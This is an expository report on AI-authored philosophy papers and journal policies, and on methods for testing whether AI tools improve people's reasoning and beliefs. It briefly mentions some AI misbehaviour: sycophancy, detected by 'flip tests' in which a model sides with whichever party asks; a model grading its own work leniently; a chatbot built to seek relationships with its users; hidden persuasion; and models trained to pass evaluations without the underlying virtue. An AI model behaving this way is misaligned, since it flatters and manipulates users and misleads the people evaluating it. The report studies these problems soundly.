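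Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the researchers had predicted that the experts would reach 80%. Ordinary participants did little better than chance. But the answers were short, and Dennett had spent decades working out the views they expressed. A model can reproduce a philosopher's opinions and turns of phrase without being able to defend a new thesis through a whole article.

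### The Goldstein article

The article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* did defend a thesis, but it came from Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. He compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student. According to the introduction to his *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a post of 13 August 2026 on the news blog Daily Nous, he also focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts. Anthropic's Claude did the rest, including most of the writing.

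The journal knew this when it published the article. It named Goldstein as the only author and mentioned Claude in the acknowledgments. The editor-in-chief, Jason Brennan, explained that the publisher, Wiley, does not allow AI systems as authors (Svensson 2026, *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*). Goldstein also included an account of how he had worked with Claude.

A PhD student who had written most of a paper would normally expect to be named as an author. The philosopher Kyle van Oosterum thinks people should treat AI much as they treat human helpers. *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg 2026) describes van Oosterum's principle, which lets a writer ask an AI for objections or cuts, as she might ask an assistant, but not take credit for an article it wrote. Goldstein openly acknowledged Claude's work, so he didn't break that rule. But Wiley's policy doesn't allow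 an AI to be named as an author, the most obvious form of credit, and a reader who looked only at the first page would not learn who had written the article.

Brennan accepted that it was "a reasonable question" whether journals should require more prominent disclosure in such cases. He added that readers' comments might inform the journal's eventual policy (quoted in Linacre, 2026, *Philosophically speaking*). Readers then left more than 340 comments. Some agreed with Goldstein that the aim is to discover new, important truths and that AI helps, while others, by Svensson's account, wanted to resign and write with pen and paper in the woods. Many critics called the article wordy and clumsy, to which Svensson replies that philosophy already had this problem.

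On 24 August, eleven days after Goldstein's post, the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content from then on. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the reasoning, which Seth Lazar, an associate editor, had shared online. According to this reasoning, journals spread new knowledge and also identify and credential talented researchers. There are many other ways to spread knowledge but few other ways to credential researchers. The talent that journals credential is roughly what people can do alone or with other researchers.

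Suppose two people apply for the same lectureship, and each has one article in the journal. One spent two years working out an argument, while the other gave Claude a thesis and corrected its drafts. The second may be skilled, but the hiring committee can no longer treat publication there as evidence that an applicant can build an argument unaided. This would be a problem even if both articles were excellent, so the ban does not imply that Claude's philosophy was bad.

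The claim that knowledge can be shared in many other ways is less convincing, because journals also help readers decide what is worth reading. Maximilian Noichl, who made the map of the philosophy of AI, warns in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that AI-generated text is increasingly clogging the servers where philosophers post unrefereed papers. A brilliant AI-written paper could easily go unread there.

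### What other journals allow

Journals disagree about how much AI help is acceptable. For example, an ethicist might ask Claude for objections to her draft, answer one of them in the paper, and then have Claude tighten a rambling paragraph.

Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* sets out the rules at the journal *Ethics*, which took effect before the Goldstein case. An author who presents an objection from Claude as her own commits plagiarism. She has to disclose which tool she used and how. She may also have to find whoever first made the objection, since Claude could have learned it from that person's work. Using AI to edit a paragraph is probably fine. Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, wrote in the comments that he sees AI editing as similar to using a thesaurus or a copy-editor, because the ideas are still the author's. But the editors value original human ideas, so they may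 prefer an equally good paper whose ideas all came from its author.

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* is stricter. Under the *BJPS AI Policy* (2026), which the journal's editors announced in October, she must declare both uses, with the dates and the exact wording of her prompts, and the referees will see the declaration. Either use makes the editors more likely to reject the paper without sending it to referees. They would be happier if she had used AI only to draw up a first reading list. They describe the policy as precautionary and expect to change it as AI and professional opinion develop.

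She could not submit the paper to the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal* because its *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to the content, style or citations.

These rules are hard to enforce. Noichl estimates that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some help from AI. He ran an open-source detector on a sample of 11,957 papers from several years and set its threshold to flag only 1% of those from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. If the detector wrongly flags newer papers at the same rate, these errors account for about one of the 12 percentage points. So the estimate is fairly credible, though a different detector or threshold would change it.

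The detector is much less useful for deciding what to do about a particular author. It looks for any text that has passed through an AI, and Noichl says it is still difficult to tell editing and translation from full generation. *Ethics* treats these uses very differently. A detector that examines prose also can't identify an argument that an author took from Claude but wrote up entirely in her own words.

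Editors from *Ethics*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, *Mind* and several other journals will discuss a coordinated response to AI use in research at New York University in April 2027, according to Weinberg's *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026). The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that such a diverse field can or should coordinate. He would prefer parts of the profession to develop different responses without undercutting one another. This approach has some merit while nobody knows which policy works, but if one journal would refuse a paper, its author could send it to another.

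### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

The simplest argument for publishing AI-written philosophy is that journals exist to circulate excellent work, and a sound argument for an important conclusion is still sound if Claude wrote it. Supporters often compare philosophy with medicine, where nobody would refuse a cure for cancer because an AI had found it. But a trial can show whether a cure works, whereas referees mostly have no ground truth to check a philosophy paper against.

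Eric Schwitzgebel, who helped build the Dennett model, accepts that a good argument is good whoever makes it. His objection, in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), is that readers have limited time, and an expert's decision to write something is evidence that it deserves some of that time. He thinks human experts still reason better than language models, and that their choice of words reflects distinctions they may not know they are making. An expert who merely approves an AI's draft provides weaker evidence, because it is easy to accept a sentence that is only roughly right.

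One reader, Dale Miller, replied that this matters for an unknown paper found online but much less for one that *Ethics* has published, since publication is already strong evidence of quality. Whether he is right depends on how good the submissions are and how often referees make mistakes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of human-written submissions are worth reading but only 2% of AI-written ones are. Referees accept 80% of the worthwhile papers and 5% of the others. For every 1,000 submissions of each kind:

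| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile papers submitted | 200 | 20 |
| Worthwhile papers accepted | 160 | 16 |
| Other papers accepted | 40 | 49 |
| Share of accepted papers worth reading | 80% | about 25% |

With these numbers, readers could still infer a lot about a paper's quality from whether a human or an AI wrote it, even after refereeing. They could infer nothing from this if the AI-written submissions were as good as the human ones to begin with. An expert chose the thesis of Goldstein's article and corrected the drafts, so Schwitzgebel's argument applies less strongly to it than to the mass of "AI-generated papers of dubious quality" that Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, says journals are receiving. If models came to write better philosophy than people, the same argument would count in favour of AI authorship.

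### Speed and understanding

Another argument for AI-written philosophy is that people may need answers quickly. Bentham's Bulldog makes this argument in an essay on whether AI can do philosophy. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros suggest that AI could affect philosophy as much as writing did. They are now building Pensatura, a system to supply "philosophy on demand" to people facing consequential decisions.

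Pensatura uses separate AI tasks to investigate sources, develop arguments and examine objections, then combines the results into an answer. Clay (2026) explains in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* that it keeps a record of every argument. The record lists the premises and states how they are supposed to support the conclusion, and later inquiries can challenge either. For example, an argument might run from "this AI system reports pain" to "this AI system probably feels pain". A critic could accept the premise but dispute that it supports the conclusion, because the system learned to talk about pain from human writing. Where an argument can be written in a formal language, the proof checker Lean tests whether the conclusion follows.

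Storing the steps this way should make errors easier to find, but it won't settle whether the premises are true. The prototype so far deals only with philosophical questions about AI research. The need for speed also gives journals little reason to publish AI's work, because a minister who wants an answer this week can't wait months for referees. Publication would help mainly by exposing the reasoning to critics before anyone had to rely on it.

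Dan Kaufman thinks the idea of speeding up the discovery of philosophical truths is a mistake. He writes in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* that philosophers have disagreed about free will and morality for millennia and show no sign of converging on a "pile of truths". He sees philosophy as closer to literature. He thinks it matters where an idea came from, because philosophy expresses a particular person's outlook and history, and conversation with other people is part of the work.

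One reader answered that the lack of progress is partly an illusion. Philosophers once debated whether matter consists of atoms, but people stopped calling the question philosophy once science answered it. Another reader, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, argued that philosophers can make progress even without settling which theory is true, by learning which arguments fail and which objections each theory faces. Much of that work is testing claims against objections in different combinations, which AI should be very good at.

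Kaufman's point seems stronger for some kinds of philosophy than others. An essay on what it is like to grow old loses something if its author isn't growing old, while a proof that two principles conflict loses very little. The BJPS editors also stress people over results, describing philosophy as a discipline "by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding. But a reader can gain understanding from an AI-written paper, just as a student can from a textbook whose author she knows nothing about. The author misses out by getting less practice at working out the argument, which gives philosophers a reason to go on writing but is a weaker reason to keep a good paper from everyone else.

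### Disclosure can punish honesty

Nearly everyone in this debate wants authors to say how they used AI, but Loi (2025) argues in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* that disclosure rules harm the reputations of authors who follow them. At the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, for instance, an author who admits that Claude supplied an example could make her paper more likely to be rejected before any referee reads it, while hiding this would risk a retraction only if somebody found out.

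Few academics seem to disclose help from AI. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument cited a study by He and Bu (2025) in which only 76 of about 75,000 academic papers disclosed it. Goldstein disclosed everything, and the journal responded to the uproar by banning what he had done, which is unlikely to encourage others to disclose.

Dropping the rules would leave readers without the evidence Schwitzgebel wants them to have. Loi proposes a separate venue for philosophy written openly with AI, where authors would have no reason to hide it. This also addresses the worry about credentials, because a hiring committee would know what a publication there meant. The venue would work only if good philosophers would publish there, and one known for AI-assisted work might start with a poor reputation.

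Another approach is to collect the disclosure but hide it from the people judging the work. The Marc Sanders Foundation, which awards philosophy prizes, is trying something like this in 2027. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* that it will run its usual prize in philosophy of mind alongside a one-time prize that allows AI-assisted essays. Entrants for the new prize are on their honour to disclose their AI use and prompts, but must remove any sign of it from the essay. The judges will know that AI help is allowed, but not whether a particular author used it.

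### What a published paper shows about AI

Goldstein's article shows that an expert working with Claude can produce a paper that a leading journal will publish. Its publication is weaker evidence that Claude's work meets the journal's usual standard, because Brennan also regarded publishing it as an experiment and hoped it would start a discussion. A dull paper on the same thesis by an unknown human would not have had that advantage. Publication also does not show that the thesis is true.

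Claude's contribution is also hard to separate from Goldstein's. Choosing a thesis worth defending may be the most difficult part of writing a philosophy paper, and someone without his training might not have noticed the errors he corrected. When Kirgis and colleagues left AI agents to do machine-learning research on their own, the resulting papers received clear rejections. Philosophy is a different subject, but the contrast suggests that Goldstein's direction may have mattered a great deal. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability unless we know how many similar attempts failed.

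Critics can make the mistake of changing the test whenever AI passes it. Meng and colleagues found that as the philosophers they interviewed recognised more formal competence in AI, they drew sharper boundaries around what counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. Weinberg (2026) discusses this pattern in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*. The philosophers may have been learning what they had valued all along, or they may have been protecting a conclusion they had already reached. It would help if critics set their standard before seeing the work.

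A Forethought-funded competition for AI-written philosophy should provide more evidence. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and results are due at the end of January. Each entrant had to submit a methodology report, which should make it easier to tell an essay that an AI wrote largely alone from one that a philosopher fixed over twenty drafts. The winning entry will show the best AI work among those submitted, but a decision-maker who consults such a system will usually get output closer to its average.

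The Sanders prizes will allow a rough comparison between people who may use AI and people working without it. Each prize is worth $20,000 and has a deadline at the end of February, and *Analytic Philosophy* will publish both winning essays. But authors choose which contest to enter, and those in the AI-assisted one don't have to use AI. If the AI-assisted contest produces the better winning essay, that could be because a better philosopher entered it.

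## How can one tell whether a tool improves reasoning?

People can get better answers with an AI tool without becoming better at reasoning. Suppose trainee social workers get 60% of a set of reasoning questions right on their own and 75% with an AI assistant. Researchers then take the assistant away and set new questions of the same difficulty, and the trainees get 55%. Their performance rose by 15 points with the tool, but their unaided performance, or how well they reason once the tool is gone, fell by five.

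Which score matters more depends on the job. A trainee who will always have the assistant at her desk may care mostly about the 75% scored with its help. But if she has to decide during a home visit whether a child is safe, the unaided score matters more, because she will be relying on her own judgment.

The five-point fall also means little without a comparison group. Trainees who practised without AI might have improved to 65%, in which case the assistant left the others' scores ten points lower than they would have been. Or they might also have dropped to 55% because everyone was tired, in which case the assistant did no harm.

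The groups being compared have to be alike at the start, and researchers can accidentally make them differ. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, compared people who practised fractions with and without AI, then tested everyone without it. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, probably because the AI had given weak solvers answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment and screened people before any AI help, the gap in unaided scores shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

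Scores during practice can be a poor guide to what people have learned. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of undergraduates learning statistics, students with unrestricted use of a language model had the highest average in the last practice session. But on the unaided quiz that followed, they scored 16 points lower than students who had used a guided version. The groups were small enough that this gap could be due to chance.

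Finding out whether a tool helped people requires testing them, because their own judgments can be wrong. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use AI on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They gained about three points, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), but overestimated their scores by about four.

### Accuracy where answers exist

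The most reliable measure is accuracy on questions whose answers can be checked. The percentage correct can mislead on its own, because it depends on how hard the questions are. As Astral Codex Ten's *the ai superforecasters are here* points out, nobody is impressed by a perfect record of predicting that the sun will rise.

For forecasts, researchers usually use the Brier score. They count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract this from the probability the forecaster gave, and square the difference. The score for N forecasts is the average:

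Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is the outcome. Lower scores are better. Suppose the woman deciding about her father gives an 80% chance that a care home will offer him a room this month, and it does. She scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. She also gives a 30% chance that he will fall again before the spring, and he does, so she scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Her average is 0.265. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes, someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25, so she would have done slightly better on these two questions by saying 50% to both.

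Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% instead, her expected score is 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), the best-known trial of an AI forecasting assistant, asked 991 people six questions, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. The answers were quantities, so the study measured how far each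 forecast was from the true value.

Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the deliberately poor one. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance, but it is surprising because the poor assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. It overestimated the Mediterranean arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

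One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, accounts for most of the puzzle. Many participants guessed far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with Bitcoin's price, and the poor assistant pushed them towards much larger numbers. Without that question, the good assistant cut error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to leave it out, so this is weaker evidence than their main result. Evidently, a single question can make a six-question trial rank two tools in the wrong order.

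Even then, the poor assistant helped. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing a forecast makes people think harder. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day may also benefit from any figure of roughly the right size, even one that is 46% too high. The trial can't separate these explanations, because nobody made further forecasts after losing the assistant. It also had no group working without AI.

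A newer and much smaller study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), looked at how people in Berkeley used AI to answer real prediction-market questions. It used Brier scores multiplied by 100, where lower is better and always saying 50% earns 25. People without AI averaged 14.7, and four AI models working alone averaged 5.5. Among those who had AI, the 24 who mostly adopted its answer averaged 10.4. The nine who used it to check a guess they had already made averaged 31.7, worse than always saying 50%. Another nine went back and forth with it, exploring what might make the forecast wrong, and averaged 3.8.

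Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, so the nine who did best may have done well because of traits they already had. They were more curious and more intellectually humble than the rest. The 24 who mostly copied beat the people working alone, although they added little reasoning of their own. If a trial measured only accuracy with the tool, their result would count as better forecasting. Another 30 people worked with a model that asked questions and withheld answers. The likely copiers among them scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI.

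As AI forecasts improve, people will be able to score better by copying them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a more recent contest in which ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin that could easily be chance. A person can now get an excellent score by repeating the AI's forecasts. A trial of a forecasting assistant therefore needs to compare users' scores with the AI's own score, and also to test users without the AI.

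Individual accuracy can also improve while a group's judgment gets worse. Suppose a hundred analysts each miss by about 10%, some too high and some too low. Their errors mostly cancel, so the average of their estimates will usually be within 2% of the truth. If they all adopt an assistant's estimate that is 8% too high, each analyst becomes a little more accurate, but the average is now off by 8%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this danger, which arises when many people privately consult one authoritative source. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for such an effect on group forecasts and found no consistent loss of accuracy.

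### Calibration

A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested whether watching an AI can teach this. Three hundred novices looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells, seeing the right answer after each, then another 100, seeing an AI's answer after each, and then took a final test alone.

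The AI was right 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts. Only the group that saw the over-cautious probabilities became better calibrated.

Most of the improvement in this group's Brier score came from calibration. When half the cells are blasts, the score is roughly 0.25, plus a term for calibration error, minus a term for how well the person's judgments separate blasts from other cells. The group's score fell from about 0.25 + 0.063 − 0.058 = 0.255 to about 0.25 + 0.041 − 0.068 = 0.223. Their ability to tell the cells apart did not clearly improve more than the other groups' did, and further analysis suggests that they had become less sure of everything without learning which cells were hard.

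This is a real gain for overconfident people, though the final test came in the same session and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The experiment also shows how calibration can be a misleading measure. Someone who says 50% for every cell in it is perfectly calibrated but no help to a doctor. Similarly, a reflection assistant that made all its users a little less certain might seem to have taught them humility, even if they were no better at noticing which of their opinions were wrong.

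The result is also a problem for designers, because people learned nothing about calibration from the accurately stated probabilities. The study proposes keeping the true probabilities available and telling learners when a display shows adjusted ones.

### Consistency across similar cases

Researchers can measure consistency even when they don't know the right answer. For example, they might show someone eight pairs of cases about an elderly parent, where the two cases in each pair differ only in whether the parent is a mother or a father. If the person's advice differs within three pairs before using a tool and within one pair afterwards, they have become more consistent.

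But a person who recommends a care home in all 16 cases is consistent and may still be wrong in most of them. To catch this, the researchers could add pairs that differ in something important, such as whether the parent wants to move. They would ask participants beforehand which differences ought to matter, then check whether the advice changes when it should. This still tests people only against their own standards, so someone who sincerely believes that a parent's wishes are irrelevant would pass.

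### Ratings of arguments

Another approach is to have experts or AI models grade people's reasons. Researchers do this for group discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which scores features such as whether speakers justify their demands. Graders can recognise a good objection that no answer key contains, but they can also mistake good writing for good thinking. Ming cites studies in which the fluency of AI-assisted prose swayed expert graders. This is a serious problem for trials of AI tools, because people who have talked to a chatbot may pick up its phrasing.

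In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts preferred advice from language models to the top-voted advice on Reddit, and found it warmer. They also rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. They compared texts, so their ratings can't show whether the advice helped anyone.

Researchers can reduce the influence of style by rewriting every participant's reasons in the same plain prose before grading. They can also ask graders narrow questions, such as whether the person considered that her father might refuse to go, instead of asking for an overall mark. AI graders are cheaper but have their own biases. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted almost twice as many of its own counterexamples as human judges did. High agreement between graders is reassuring only if they don't all favor the same kind of prose.

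### Later endorsement

The weakest measure is whether people still endorse a decision weeks or months later, but it comes closest to measuring what a reflection assistant is meant to achieve. Forethought's plan for a reflection coach relies on it.

People readily follow an AI's advice whether or not it helps them, so their following it doesn't show that it helped. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75% of them later said they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the follow-up came two weeks later and that the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. But the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with a casual conversation.

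How people feel during a conversation can also mislead. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial of an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users. The AI improved their mood in the moment, but the benefit faded and their psychological health did not improve.

Even sincere, lasting endorsement can come from persuasion, such as the hidden kind Teng and colleagues tested. People also have reasons to defend a choice they can't undo. A daughter who has sold her father's house may find it hard to say that he should have stayed. A high rate of endorsement is therefore weak evidence that a tool improves reasoning, unless people who decided without the tool endorse their decisions less often.

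### Testing the tool itself

Testing an AI is cheaper than testing the people who use it. The most developed test for moral advice is AMAeval, a benchmark for "artificial moral assistants" that Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*. They wanted an assistant that lays out the moral considerations and leaves the decision to the user, so AMAeval tests its reasoning as well as its verdicts.

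The framework starts with a difficult situation. The assistant lists the possible actions and the probable consequences of each. It also takes a set of abstract values, such as loyalty or sanctity, and turns each into a precept, a statement of what the value requires in this situation. It then checks whether the consequences of each action satisfy or violate those precepts. In one example, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor's help to die. Sanctity yields the precept that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life, which helping the patient die would violate. Another value, such as care, might yield a precept that the same act satisfies.

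The benchmark tests two of these steps. Getting from "be loyal" to a particular rule takes abductive reasoning. The assistant looks for conduct that would count as loyal in this situation, and several answers may be plausible. Checking an action against the rule is deductive, because the rule and the facts should determine the answer. Galatolo and colleagues had OpenAI models write scenarios and arguments, then asked human judges to rate the arguments. In one half of the benchmark, an AI has to rate arguments as the judges did. In the other half, it writes its own arguments, and a small language model trained on the judges' ratings grades them.

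Deriving rules was harder than applying them. When the best model rated other arguments, it agreed with the judges 71% of the time on whether an action fitted a rule, a question with two possible answers. It agreed with them 39% of the time on how convincingly an argument derived the rule, a question with five possible answers.

The half with the automated grader is less trustworthy. The grader matched the human judges only about 75% of the time, yet it passed 98% of one model's deductive arguments, which may partly be because that model writes in a style the grader tends to pass. The grader also has a large effect on the final ranking. The overall winner, Qwen 2.5-32B, averaged 52 in the half based on human ratings and 83 in the half with the automated grader, and finished with 62 after a penalty for ratings that were far from the judges'. Galatolo and colleagues left out closed models and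 reasoning models, and the open models they tested are now well out of date, so the framework is likely to stay useful longer than the scores.

Forethought proposes a broader set of tests, which it calls "epistemic virtue evals". A "flip test" asks an AI about the same dispute twice, from opposite sides. For instance, a user might ask who was unreasonable in a quarrel, first as the sister and then as the brother. An AI that sides with the user both times is being sycophantic. The same method can show whether a model favours the company that built it. Other tests would score a model's calibration and penalise hedging that obscures its position. In a "pedantic mode" test, software would list every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and check each one against sources. Forethought also suggests changing the tests from time to time, so that developers can't train a model to pass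 them without giving it the underlying virtue.

Coefficient Giving set out similar principles in its request for proposals, under the headings of truthfulness, meta-reasoning and consistency. One of its tests checks whether an AI can explain its own answers. Suppose an AI says it recommended a care home because the father's house has stairs. The tester asks again, changing only the house to a bungalow. If the AI recommends the care home just as firmly, the stairs were probably not the reason. Coefficient Giving also asked for experiments on "informativeness", meaning how much better informed people are after talking to the AI. This is the only one of its examples that directly measures a change in the user.

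The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) used "epistemic uplift" as a criterion in its case-study competition, which its *Judging Criteria* define as helping a thoughtful person reason better about the case. A good entry shows which pieces of evidence the conclusion depends on and doesn't hide uncertainty. It must also be meaningfully better than what an ordinary AI research tool produces on the same question, and FLF tells judges to check this before scoring. This baseline is demanding because it rises with every new model, but it is the right one for anyone deciding whether to fund a special tool. FLF also tells judges to try each tool on a question they are curious about and to value a clear method above a polished prototype. The scores are still expert ratings and have the usual weaknesses of such ratings.

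An AI could do well on all of these tests without making its users wiser. It might reason so well that they stop reasoning for themselves, which researchers could detect only in a trial with people.

### A trial for a reflection assistant

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reflection assistant helps people decide about a parent's care. She can't mark their decisions right or wrong. She can recruit people who have to make such a decision within the next month, and assign them at random to four groups that spend the same amount of time on three sessions:

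| Group | What they do | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection assistant | Discuss the decision with the tool | This is the tool under test |
| Ordinary chatbot | Discuss the decision with the same model, without special instructions | Shows whether the design adds anything to what people already have |
| Written questions | Answer a fixed list of questions alone | Shows how much comes from stopping to think |
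| Casual conversation | Chat to the same model about hobbies | Shows how much comes from pleasant company and the passing of time |

Even an impressive trial can easily lack a useful comparison group. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial with 1,400 people, in which three groups had 12 conversations with different kinds of AI over three weeks. The fourth group had no AI and completed only the opening and closing surveys. Differences between that group and the others could therefore come partly from thinking about personal problems 12 times.

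The reflection trial also has to be large. By a common rule of thumb, detecting an effect of size d takes about 16/d² people in each group. A small effect of 0.2 would therefore require 400 people per group, or 1,600 across four groups. Paying each participant $10 for each of three sessions and two follow-ups would cost $80,000.

Before the first session, everyone writes down which way they lean, how sure they are, and why. They do so again after the last session. The researcher needs both records to interpret what comes later, though neither a change of mind nor greater confidence is a success in itself.

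Researchers can check some of the predictions involved in the decision, even though there is no correct answer to check the decision itself against. After the last session, participants could give probabilities for outcomes they can later check, such as whether a brother will visit at least twice in the next month, or whether they will want to change the arrangement within three months. The researcher can then compute Brier scores. Someone who has thought carefully about her family should make better predictions about it.

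Two weeks later, participants work without any tool on a new dilemma, such as whether a friend should lend money to a relative. Graders read their reasons, rewritten in a uniform style, without knowing which group each person was in. They note whether the person saw the main objection and what facts they wanted to find out. The same session can include matched pairs of cases to test consistency. If the assistant has taught people anything about reasoning, it should show in these results. If it helped only with the original decision, it may still be worth using, but its makers shouldn't say that it improves judgment.

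To find out whether the assistant steers people, the researcher can test two versions of it. Both ask fair questions, but one opens with examples in which honesty matters most and the other with examples in which safety does. If people reach clearly different decisions with the two versions, the choice of examples strongly influences the outcome. The researcher should tell participants beforehand that the versions differ and explain how at the end, because their decisions affect real parents.

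Three months after the sessions, participants read the best case for the option they rejected, written by someone with no connection to the tool, and say whether they still endorse what they did. The researcher has to follow up with people who dropped out and analyze everyone as part of the group they started in. In Ming's study, users of the model that withheld answers rated their satisfaction at only one or two out of ten. If dissatisfied users quit and only satisfied ones answer the last survey, the assistant will look better than it is.

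The researcher should also decide in advance what would count as failure. For example, people in the assistant group might endorse their decisions more strongly than those who answered written questions, but predict their families and reason about the loan no better. The assistant would then most likely have made them more comfortable with whatever they chose.

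## Do conversations with AI change people's beliefs and moral views?

There is much more research on whether AI changes people's minds than on whether it improves their reasoning. A short conversation with AI can shift political opinions, moral judgments and beliefs about conspiracy theories, and some of these shifts last for weeks or months. It is harder to show that people changed their minds for good reasons. Conspiracy theories are the easiest place to start because the truth is known for many of them, so researchers can at least tell whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

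### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some participants, chosen at random, then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with the model, which had been given their reasons and told to argue against the theory. The others talked to it about an unrelated topic. Everyone then rated the statement again.

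This design lets the AI respond to each believer's own evidence. Someone might think NASA faked the Moon landings because the flag seems to wave. A leaflet about the landings might not mention the flag, but the AI can explain that a rod along the top held it out.

In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who didn't (d = 1.15). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (d = 0.79). After the conversation, 27% of believers in the first experiment rated their theory as more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group. Costello and colleagues contacted people from that experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. Belief fell by about six points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

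In June 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about problems with it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September, and the main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190. The average fall in belief is still about 20% of its initial level and still lasts two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original version. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, which is better support than any reanalysis of the same data.

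### Why the conversations work

Many psychologists had thought that people hold conspiracy theories to meet emotional or social needs, which would mean that facts have little effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants' belief averaged about 82 out of 100 at the start.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
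|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version, without facts, was clearly weaker than the standard one. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories and sympathy. For example, it asked someone with a theory about 9/11 to think of the victims. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

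A second experiment tested whether a conversation was necessary. A single message written for the individual lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something else. Exchanging several messages may add a little, but most of the effect seems to come from reading a good reply to one's own reasons.

Most groups in the first experiment had fewer than 170 people, so it could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points. Warning people might well weaken the effect by a fifth, and the experiment would probably not detect that. The version without facts also lacked sources and precision, so the results can't show which of the three mattered most.

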